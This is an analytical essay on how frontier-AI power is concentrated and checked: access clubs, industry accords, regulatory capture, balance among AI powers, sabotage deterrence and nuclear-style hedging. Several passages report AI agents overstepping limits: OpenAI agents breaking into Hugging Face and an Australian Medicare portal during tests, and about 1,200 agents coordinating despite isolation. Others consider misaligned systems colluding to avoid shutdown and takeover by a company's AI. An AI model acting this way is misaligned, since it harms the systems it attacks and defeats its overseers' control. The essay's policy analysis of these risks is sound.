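The partners also gained a commercial advantage. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which the model cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could test software with a model that most of their competitors did not have. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could earn money by distributing the model to participants through their cloud services.

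Anthropic's gain is less obvious. It gave up sales to the general public and let Google, a competing developer, use its best model. In return it gained a close relationship with companies that run much of the world's software. No rule stopped competitors from offering something similar, and by July European officials had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Since competitors were only months behind, any rent from Glasswing was probably short-lived.

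Security teams that Anthropic did not choose had little recourse. The company wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this work. In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify. This is fairer than selection by invitation, but Anthropic still sets the criteria.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of checks. The companies are to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team verify the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's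 *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

The accord is voluntary and keeps nobody out of the market, so it creates no immediate rent of the kind in Cournot's model. But the signatories could still avoid the costs of a binding law if their promises persuade Congress to delay one. They could also gain if the accord's measures later become law, which the accord leaves open. Smaller developers might then have to meet standards that some of the world's richest companies had written for themselves.

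OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a private standards body since July, according to Görgen. It would define how companies report incidents and could begin work by early 2027. These companies have an obvious conflict of interest, because a company that reports an incident late would prefer a lenient deadline. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

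Görgen also stresses that governments of the Global South had no part in these decisions. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier systems and receives priority access to them. Without the text, smaller companies cannot check whether the largest developers got favourable terms.

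### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle proposed an explanation for why safety rules often suit established businesses. Some American states used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could serve both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons, and the two groups did not have to cooperate.

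In the debate about frontier AI, researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and companies that want less competition would be the bootleggers. Yandle's account does not imply that the Baptists are wrong. A ban on publishing dangerous models could save lives and also enrich OpenAI. His account is most useful for examining the details of proposed rules, since a bootlegger wants rules that restrict his competitors but not his own sales.

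Companies' positions on the Diffusion Rule fit this prediction fairly well. Nvidia sells chips, and the rule would have taken away customers without removing any competitor, so the company attacked it on the day it was published. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% under the earlier controls. Those controls helped Huawei, a Chinese competitor, which could sell to Chinese customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best products.

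Oracle objected to the cost of certifying foreign data centres. Microsoft, which the rule supposedly favoured, also wanted changes. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race* (2025), Microsoft cited a $700 million data centre expansion in Poland and objected to the country's second-tier status. But its president, Brad Smith, wanted to preserve key security provisions, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft chief urges Trump to scrap two-tier AI export policy*. The changes Microsoft wanted would have removed the limits on its own expansion while still requiring smaller competitors to meet expensive requirements.

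The companies that mainly sell models were more supportive of the rule. In March 2025 OpenAI advised the White House to keep the three tiers but move more countries into the first, and proposed that first-tier countries ban Chinese chips and models that posed security risks. The next month Anthropic asked for a lower limit on the number of chips a buyer could import without a licence, and for more money for enforcement. Such controls would have hindered foreign developers and done little harm to either company. But Anthropic's founders had worried about dangerous AI before they had a product to protect, so sincere concern could also explain its position.

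Most evidence on lobbying suggests that AI companies seek weaker rules more often than rules that shut out competitors. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften parts of the EU's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called for regulation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that regulatory capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. The interviews recorded experts' impressions and did not measure how often lobbying succeeds.

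AI companies and executives also fund opposing political groups. Leading the Future, which favours light national rules, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards and export controls on chips.

The US government openly advertised the gains the Diffusion Rule would bring to American firms. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and advanced training to stay in the United States. Glueck, who opposed the rule, wrote that officials who supported it claimed to be protecting large American cloud companies from global competition. Patel and colleagues went further and called the rule regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their analysis is good evidence of who would have gained, but proving capture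 would also require evidence that these companies had shaped the rule.

Such evidence is hard to obtain because, if anything about these benefits is hidden, it is usually the conversations that led to them. US law makes lobbyists disclose how much they spend and which issues they discuss, but not what they ask for. A company can also publicly oppose a rule after privately getting it changed in its favor. Microsoft may therefore have influenced some clauses, although its objections count against the claim that it designed the rule.

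### Whether a company could overpower states

A company with a protected market might become too powerful for its own government to control. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) begins by observing that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may soon need it to detect fraud, and armies may need it to stop other armies' drones.

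This is less dangerous while several companies have similar models, because a government can use one company's model to guard against another's. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large lead in capability, and nothing else might then be able to defend against the leading company's AI. In Cotra's example, people would have to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model, to protect them from Claude.

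The company could then gain power through the disloyal models or exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. It could sell the police and armed forces AI that obeyed its chief executive, or keep its best model for itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military. Both routes depend on very rapid progress, which Cotra does not treat as certain.

One response would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a closer race would leave each company less time to make its models safe. She is more interested in two other remedies:

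1. Companies would have to offer any model that they use internally for sale to everyone.
2. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop anyone from secretly changing this.

An outside body would have to verify both.

The sales requirement would prevent a company from keeping a secret advantage, but it conflicts with the case for restriction. Under a strict version, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview internally without also selling it to potential attackers. A narrower rule might require the company to give access to government agencies, competitors and vetted researchers. Even then, the company could run millions of copies while its customers could afford a few thousand.

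Training models to obey the law would protect a government from the firms that supply its AI. It would do less to protect citizens from a government that could change the law, or to protect people abroad, who have no vote on it. It would work only if developers had solved alignment.

Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks it much more likely that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies before any company becomes this powerful. The executive branch could then set the models' goals and release dates. The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports this view, since it showed that the US government could make a company withdraw its best models within hours. The National (2026) also observes that the White House, despite its commitment to deregulation, has not hesitated to regulate Anthropic. Companies also need electricity, buildings and staff, all of which a government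 can reach.

But in each of these cases, officials knew about the model, and the company had no means of resisting. A company that kept a far more capable system secret might not face a similar order until it was too late. The US government has also found it hard to do without a supplier it wanted to punish. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran.

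Nationalisation would only move the company's power to the government. Customers in excluded states would still depend on the same few models, and they would have even less chance of exploiting disagreements between a company and its government, because the government would control the company.

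## Whether several AI powers would check one another

If one government controlled all frontier AI, the people who depended on it would have nobody else to turn to. Several rival governments might keep one another in check through a balance of power, in which no state can dominate the rest because its rivals can defend themselves or join forces against it. Supporters of a club can therefore reply to critics who say its power would be unchecked that each member would have to consider how the others would respond.

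Two or three states with frontier AI could balance one another's power, whereas open access would also put the technology in the hands of terrorists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues for plurality because the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, which an authoritarian government can pursue without consequences at home. But it accepts that giving an unverified stranger a model that helps to make a pathogen would be irresponsible.

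Supporters of plurality claim four main benefits:

1. Rivals deter a power from abusing its AI.
2. Customers can switch to another supplier.
3. Independent developers notice misalignment that a single developer would miss.
4. Different systems fail in different ways, so some still work when others do not.

### Deterring abuse

A power that wanted to subdue another country with AI might hold back if it expected a rival to intervene. The rival would have to notice the plan, respond in time and care enough about the victim to take the risk.

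The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the timing in *The Polarity Problem*. They were thinking of power-seeking AI systems, but their reasoning also applies to states. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival is L behind the leader, and once it has caught up it needs a further D to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds when:

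A < L + D

If China kept its average lag of seven months and then needed three more to prepare a defence, an American attack would succeed only if it took less than ten months to prepare. New weapons usually take years to build, so a rival seven months behind can probably still protect itself. If AI reduced those years to weeks, even a close follower would be too late. The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two sides cannot bargain, so it overstates the danger from a cautious leader.

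Rivals are also more likely to protect themselves than to protect others. The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's rigged machines, but their caution did not protect the many countries that bought them.

### Switching suppliers

*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* considers AI systems that try to take as much as they can from people. If people can flee to a rival system, competition limits how much each system takes. A monopolist would behave like a calculating autocrat, though it would still have some reason for restraint, because it would gain from people's continued work.

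States refused help by one great power have sometimes got it from a rival. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which financed much of the dam. A country that lost access to American AI might turn to China.

For this to work, the second supplier must be willing to serve the customer, switching must not be too expensive or difficult, and the two suppliers must answer to different governments. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both answer to Washington. Switching to a Chinese supplier would replace a country's dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, although the threat to switch might win better terms from both.

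### Catching failures that one developer would miss

A developer may overlook faults in its own systems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favours many AI developers over one, argues that a single organisation would spend less than a whole industry on trying to make its systems fail, so an AI system could deceive that organisation more easily.

An incident in July 2026 shows that an outsider can notice a problem with an AI system before its developer does. During a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

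Rival states would find this kind of correction harder. China could not examine a secret American model, and if it warned that the model was dangerous, the United States might suspect a trick to slow American development. The warning would be more useful if both governments had agreed beforehand on what counts as evidence.

Having several systems might also protect people if some turned out to be misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each superintelligent system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single system would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good result, whereas if there were many, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and might protect people by forming coalitions, as small states do. The two philosophers tentatively prefer having many systems, but warn that people could become casualties of a long conflict between the systems.

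This example depends on the systems failing independently. If each of ten systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65% when they fail independently, but only 10% when they all succeed or fail together. Leading developers in the United States and China train similar kinds of model on overlapping data and learn from one another's published methods, so their systems may fail in similar ways even if the two governments are rivals. To benefit from having several systems, the powers would need to train them differently.

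Misaligned systems might also cooperate with each other against the people who run them. For example, a Chinese and an American system could help each other avoid being switched off. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes research on programs that can read one another's code and so make more reliable agreements than people can. The essay presents this ability as a way to help humans cooperate, but misaligned systems could use it too.

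Some evidence suggests that AI agents can coordinate without permission. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. All the agents belonged to one company and were working on similar tests, so this is only weak evidence that systems from rival countries would cooperate. It is stronger evidence that keeping systems formally separate may not be enough to prevent coordination.

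### What nuclear weapons suggest about numbers

The longest debate about whether a dangerous technology is safer in more hands concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that their slow spread would make war less likely. A state that attacks a nuclear power risks its own destruction, so it has little reason to fight for anything less than survival. The defender can deter an attack it could not stop, as long as it can punish the attacker afterwards.

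Waltz also thought that two great powers were safer than several. Several powers have to guess who will side with whom, and losing an ally can be disastrous, while two powers each know where the main danger lies and rely mostly on their own strength. In 1978, for example, the Soviet Union accounted for more than 90% of the Warsaw Pact's military spending, and the United States for about 60% of NATO's. Waltz saw no conflict between these two views, because he did not expect a small nuclear arsenal to make its owner a great power.

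Waltz's preference for two powers would favour a club of the United States and China over a larger one. His argument about deterrence is harder to apply to AI. He points out that a missile remains useful when an enemy builds a better one, since missiles do not have to fight each other, whereas the British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906. AI systems that attack and defend computer networks are more like battleships, so a year-old model might not deter anyone. The United States and China would still have their nuclear weapons, but a third AI power might not have any.

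Scott Sagan, another political scientist, disagreed with Waltz in a debate that the two published as a book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan accepts that leaders want to avoid a nuclear war but doubts that the organisations under them will always act accordingly. For deterrence to be stable, he argues, three conditions must hold:

1. No state attacks a rival that is still building its first weapons.
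2. Each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack.
3. Nobody uses the weapons by accident or without authority.

Military organisations can undermine all three. Officers often prefer to attack while they have the advantage, and they tend to leave the political consequences to others. Organisations also follow routines that suit one department but not the country. Sagan looks first for such problems in the United States, because its strong civilian control of the military makes it a hard test for his theory. He compares the Cold War to walking across thin ice, because two states managing it once does not prove that others can.

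AI may make Sagan's third condition harder to meet because AI agents, unlike nuclear warheads, can act without orders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. His first condition could also be fragile, because a leading state that expected to lose its advantage within months would have little time for diplomacy.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. The long absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence for Waltz than it seems. Even with a 1% risk in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet test, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been 46%. *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimbala, 2017) adds that several regional rivalries may be much harder to manage than the Cold War was.

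### Mutual restraint instead of fear

*Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* argues that fear of destruction cannot be a permanent basis for international order and that nuclear powers need to build trust. The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further in *Bounding Power*, arguing that security requires avoiding both anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, and hierarchy, in which one power rules the others. A balance of power leaves states in anarchy, while a monopoly on frontier AI could create a hierarchy.

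Deudney calls his alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another. One of his examples is the American union between 1787 and 1861, when the federal government had no monopoly on legitimate force but the states were not fully independent. A negarchy of AI powers might give each member a way to shut down the others' largest training runs, so that none could seek dominance without the consent of the rest.

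Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, objects that Deudney does not explain how the world could reach such an arrangement without the violence and hierarchy he wants to avoid. The American example is only partly reassuring, since the union broke down in a civil war. The founding states had also just fought a war on the same side, whereas the United States and China have no comparable experience to build on. Still, Deudney's theory identifies something that a balance of power lacks, which is an arrangement to keep any rival from getting too far ahead. Without one, rivals can restrain each other for years and then stop as soon as one of them gains a large enough lead.

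### How a race could make accidents more likely

Competition could also make each power more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

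The teams also dislike one another's success to a degree e, called enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, the cut only makes disaster more likely. The gain and the loss are equal when:

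s = μ / (en)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams are completely safe when μ is at least en. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If μ stays at 1 but enmity, e, falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and 60% with five. In this model, a small group of powers that trusted one another would be much safer than a small group of enemies.

Information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether the teams learn only their own abilities or everyone's. More teams usually mean more risk, but not when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

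The model leaves out every benefit of plurality described above. It has one race and one winner, and nobody can inspect or deter a rival or repair the damage. It is a good reason to expect that adding powers will make accidents more likely, but it is no basis for judging whether the added risk outweighs the protection against abuse. Its assumption that everyone is racing may also be wrong. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it to start.

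### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage can stop any power from trying to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that builds a superintelligent AI endangers its rivals if it loses control of the AI, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

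They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spying on developers and their data centres.
2. Secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Threats or attacks against targets unrelated to AI.

A state could try to protect its data centre by burying it, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore believe that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, even without a treaty.

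To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another and build large data centres far from cities. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify those data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. Inspections could help governments distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service. AI inspectors might one day check a project's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time.

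Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would at best prevent one superpower from dominating another. Brazil, for example, could not credibly threaten an American data centre, so MAIM would give it no direct protection against being cut off from American models.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Barnett and Scher point out that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a large project would be hard to hide because a rival would track the movements of leading researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked. But finding a data centre is easier than knowing what happens inside it. A sudden improvement in algorithms could happen on chips that a rival had already counted and considered harmless.

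Better information could also do harm. MAIM depends on rivals knowing a good deal about each other's progress, but in *Racing to the Precipice* such knowledge often leads teams to take more risks. Inspections would have to come with a believable threat or an agreement to slow down, to keep a power that learns it is behind from cutting corners on safety.

The threat must also be believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that governments would all have to believe that going ahead carried a substantial risk of sabotage or war. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might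 do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has had mixed results. Barnett and Scher mention American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied operations against Germany's during the Second World War. Iran soon recovered, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. An AI developer might recover even faster if it kept a copy of its model elsewhere, though it could not quickly replace a destroyed data centre.

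With more AI powers, more governments might attack by mistake. If each rival had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it had to strike a given project, the chance of an unnecessary attack would be 5% with one rival and 19% with four. A government that feared such an attack might also prepare to retaliate, which would look threatening to the others.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that these dangers are not decisive, because an unrestrained race could also lead to war. Deterrence might at least delay very advanced AI and give researchers more time to make it safe. But they expect deterrence to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will make projects harder to police. They also worry that states would build AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed its rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a way to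 slow an open bid for dominance than as a lasting check on powerful states.

### Agreement at everyone else's expense

Rivals that distrust each other can still share an interest in keeping others out, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed by supporting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material and chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for similar cooperation with China to keep AI chips away from terrorists.

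Cooperation between two AI powers could make everyone safer. But two governments that jointly tracked every AI chip could also agree to deny chips to a country such as Indonesia, or tolerate each other's abuses within separate spheres of influence. Customers could then no longer switch from one power to the other, and neither power would have much reason to defend a country in the other's sphere.

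Supporters of a balance among AI powers face a difficulty, because the powers must cooperate enough to avoid a war and a reckless race, but not so much that they act as one. Two governments can agree to act as one more easily than five can, which counts against Waltz's preference for two powers.

### How many powers would be safest

A simple model can combine the risks of accident and abuse. Suppose that each of n powers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. Suppose also that an attempt to abuse AI on a large scale succeeds only if every power joins in or lets it happen, and that each does so with a probability of 30%, independently of the rest. The accident risk grows with n in the same way as for independent developers, while the risk of abuse shrinks. The total is:

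1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup> × (1 − 0.3<sup>n</sup>)

This gives a total risk of 31.4% with one power, 12.6% with two and 8.4% with three, but 18.3% with ten. Adding a second power reduces the risk of abuse from 30% to 9%, which far outweighs the accident risk it might add. By the time a fourth is added, hardly any risk of abuse remains.

These numbers are invented, and other assumptions give different answers.

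| Assumption | 1 power | 2 powers | 3 powers | 5 powers | 10 powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 31.4% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% | 18.3% |
| Each power's accident risk is 10% | 37.0% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 41.1% | 65.1% |
| Racing adds 2 points to each power's accident risk for every extra power | 31.4% | 16.1% | 19.2% | 41.1% | 89.3% |
| Each pair of powers also has a 5% chance of a catastrophic war | 31.4% | 17.0% | 21.5% | 46.0% | 91.9% |
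| If one power attempts abuse, each other power goes along with a probability of 80% | 31.4% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 21.6% |
| Rivals do not restrain abuse at all, so its risk stays at 30% | 31.4% | 32.8% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 42.8% |

Two powers are safest if accidents are likely, if competition makes everyone more careless, or if any two powers might go to war. The risk of war grows especially fast because the number of pairs rises from one with two powers to 45 with ten. If powers tend to collude, a larger number is safer because at least one is more likely to object. The lowest risk in that row, 20.0%, comes with seven powers. But if rivals do not restrain abuse at all, more powers only increase the risk of accidents, so a single power is safest.

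The result also depends on how much one trusts a single power. With a 2% accident risk and independent decisions, two powers are safer than one whenever a lone power's chance of abuse is above about 2%. Someone who trusted one government almost completely could therefore prefer a monopoly. Because the model counts an accident and an abuse as equally bad, a reader who thinks people could recover from most accidents but not from permanent domination should prefer more powers than the table suggests.

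Only states that can act independently should count towards n. A British frontier project that relied on American chips would be another place where an accident or theft could happen, but it could hardly restrain the American government, which could cut off its chip supply.

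## How excluded states keep the option to build

A country that cannot restrain the few states allowed to build frontier AI may still want to be able to manage without them. It could buy chips and hire engineers, without training a frontier model, and keep both ready in case it lost access to foreign AI. It would then have latency, meaning that it has the means to build a capability quickly but has not built it. Hedging means deliberately maintaining latency in case the present arrangement fails.

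Both ideas come from the study of nuclear weapons, where states have often stopped short of building a weapon. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) lists 21 states that explored nuclear weapons but never built any, compared with nine that have them now.

### How hedging differs from building and cheating

A country with a large civilian nuclear industry may know much of what it needs for a bomb without planning to make one, and would probably need more than two years to build one. A hedger deliberately acquires the rest of what a bomb requires. The most advanced hedgers reach what Levite and Dalton call the nuclear threshold, from which they could make a bomb within about three to six months. Levite and Dalton compare hedgers to serious mountain climbers, who look like day hikers on the lower path but are the only ones who carry equipment up to the base camp.

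Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, separates hedging, in which a state has not yet decided to build a bomb, from three ways of pursuing one. A "sprinter", such as the United States or the Soviet Union, builds as fast as it can because nobody can stop it. A "hider" builds in secret because a stronger country would otherwise intervene. In "sheltered pursuit", a great power tolerates the programme for reasons of its own, as the United States did with Pakistan's in the 1980s.

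The law treats states that keep the option to build a nuclear weapon differently from states that build one in secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to manufacture nuclear weapons, but it does not define where manufacturing begins, and a state may withdraw with ninety days' notice. According to Levite and Dalton, many governments would give up the bomb only if they could keep the option of building one in an emergency. Negotiators of a treaty on frontier AI would face a similar choice between forbidding a training run and forbidding the means to carry one out.

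In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, Levite (2019) argues that analysts have repeatedly inferred a desire for nuclear weapons where little or none existed, because they did not consider other reasons for the activity they observed.

### What Japan, Brazil and Iran gained

In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) explains why latency sometimes wins concessions. A government that wants concessions for not building a bomb must convince the other side of both a threat to build it if it gets nothing and a promise to hold back if it gets what it wants. Being closer to a bomb makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. After studying Japan, South Korea and North Korea, Volpe concludes that a state bargains best around the point where it can produce the nuclear material for a bomb.

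Japan has been at that point since the 1970s, when it began to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. It keeps more than eight tonnes of plutonium in the country. The IAEA assumes a first bomb needs eight kilograms, so this would be enough for about a thousand bombs. Levite and Dalton think Japan could develop nuclear weapons within months, though they find little public evidence that it has active plans to do so.

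Japanese officials used the country's unrestricted nuclear programme as leverage to press the United States to return Okinawa, which it did in 1972. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of Narang's later book *Seeking the Bomb*, relates that Japanese leaders have hinted at going nuclear whenever their security seemed to worsen, and that the United States has each time repeated its promise to protect them. Narang calls this "insurance hedging", because Japan would build a bomb only if American protection failed. Washington has also openly accepted Japan's latency. In 1988 it consented to Japanese enrichment and reprocessing, to an extent it has never allowed South Korea. But many Japanese people oppose nuclear weapons altogether, so fear of losing American protection may not be the only thing holding the government back.

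Brazil's armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s and prepared two shafts for test explosions. Argentina, its rival, had a similar programme. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* classes both as "technical hedgers", states that had the technology but did not turn it into weapons. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites. Brazil sealed the shafts in 1990, and in 1991 the two governments created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries.

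Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998 but kept its ability to enrich uranium. Its navy still runs an enrichment plant meant to supply civilian reactors and a future nuclear submarine. This approach let Brazil end a costly rivalry and get foreign technology more easily without giving up its latent ability to build a weapon. Other governments have mostly accepted this, although Brazil refuses the more intrusive inspections that the IAEA has offered since 1997.

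Iran began by cheating in secret. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, dates Iran's attempt to make bomb material at undeclared sites to between 1999 and 2003, and perhaps as late as 2009. According to Volpe, the exposure of those sites forced Iran to negotiate to avoid a military attack. In 2015 it accepted limits in return for relief from economic sanctions. The limits lengthened the time it needed to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

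The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, a level with no clear civilian purpose in its programme. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. In 2024 a former head of its nuclear agency compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox were already finished. Israel held back for years after Iran passed limits that Israeli leaders had called unacceptable. It attacked in June 2025, apparently because it had concluded that Iran was moving from being able to build a bomb to building one. The United States joined that attack, and both countries began a broader war against Iran in February 2026.

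In July 2026, Levite and Dalton wrote that Iranian officials claimed to want to keep their nuclear gains but go no further. It was not yet clear whether Iran would rebuild its ability to make a bomb, actually make one, or retreat. Its leaders might reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb had left them vulnerable to attack, because North Korea has faced no similar attack since it built nuclear weapons.

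Japan had material for far more bombs than Iran, yet the United States protected Japan and bombed Iran, so how close a state is to a bomb does not determine how others respond. Japan is an American ally with a large nuclear power industry that explains its plutonium, while Iran had hidden facilities and was hostile to both countries that attacked it. Brazil had reassured the neighbour with most reason to fear it. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

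### What a state needs to build frontier AI quickly

An excluded state that wants to keep the option to build frontier AI would need chips, electricity, trained staff, data and preferably copies of strong existing models. An H100-class chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts. Many countries can supply that, but a new grid connection may take years.

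Staff may be harder to obtain. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, suggests that Meta had trouble reaching the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers, despite its abundant chips and data. Most training text is publicly available online, but the expensive data comes from experts who write and grade examples, and companies usually keep it private.

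A state with a copy of a strong open-weight model can adapt it immediately, use it to write code and produce training examples, or run it if access to better models ends. A state that keeps the option to build nuclear weapons has no close equivalent, because it is not allowed to keep even an older bomb.

The time needed for the main training run is easier to calculate. If a run needs C operations and a state has N chips, each of which can do f operations a second and achieves a share u of that speed in practice, the time in seconds is:

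T = C / (N × f × u)

For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, together do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 25 times as large as GPT-4's, would take them about 145 days. The table shows the time needed with other numbers of similar chips.

| Chips | What has or had that number | Time for the run |
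|---|---|---|
| 750 | A Chinese customer at the limit in the US rule of November 2026 | 53 years |
| 24,000 | Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany | 603 days |
| 49,901 | A second-tier country at its basic cap under the Diffusion Rule | 290 days |
| 79,000 | The G7 without the United States, in known clusters, October 2025 | 183 days |
| 100,000 | One planned EU "gigafactory" | 145 days |

These figures hold only if the state already has the chips in one place, or can link several sites efficiently, and the first attempt works. They also leave out the experiments before the main run and the additional training after it. If the main run used only a tenth of the project's total computing power, the whole project would take about four years on 100,000 chips. A hedger could do much of the experimental work in advance, but it would then look more like a state that had decided to build.

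Nuclear estimates have a similar weakness. Analysts usually count only the time needed to produce the fissile material, because that is easiest to measure, but a state also has to design the weapon and a way to deliver it. Experts inside a programme can be wrong too. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress towards a bomb than was technically possible.

### Hard to recognise and quick to decay

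Inspectors can look for a few nuclear activities that have little peaceful use, such as enriching uranium above 20% or casting it as metal. AI has no comparable activity to look for, because the same chips can answer bank customers' questions one week and train a frontier model the next. Large training runs need especially fast connections between chips, but a company may also install these to run big models for its customers.

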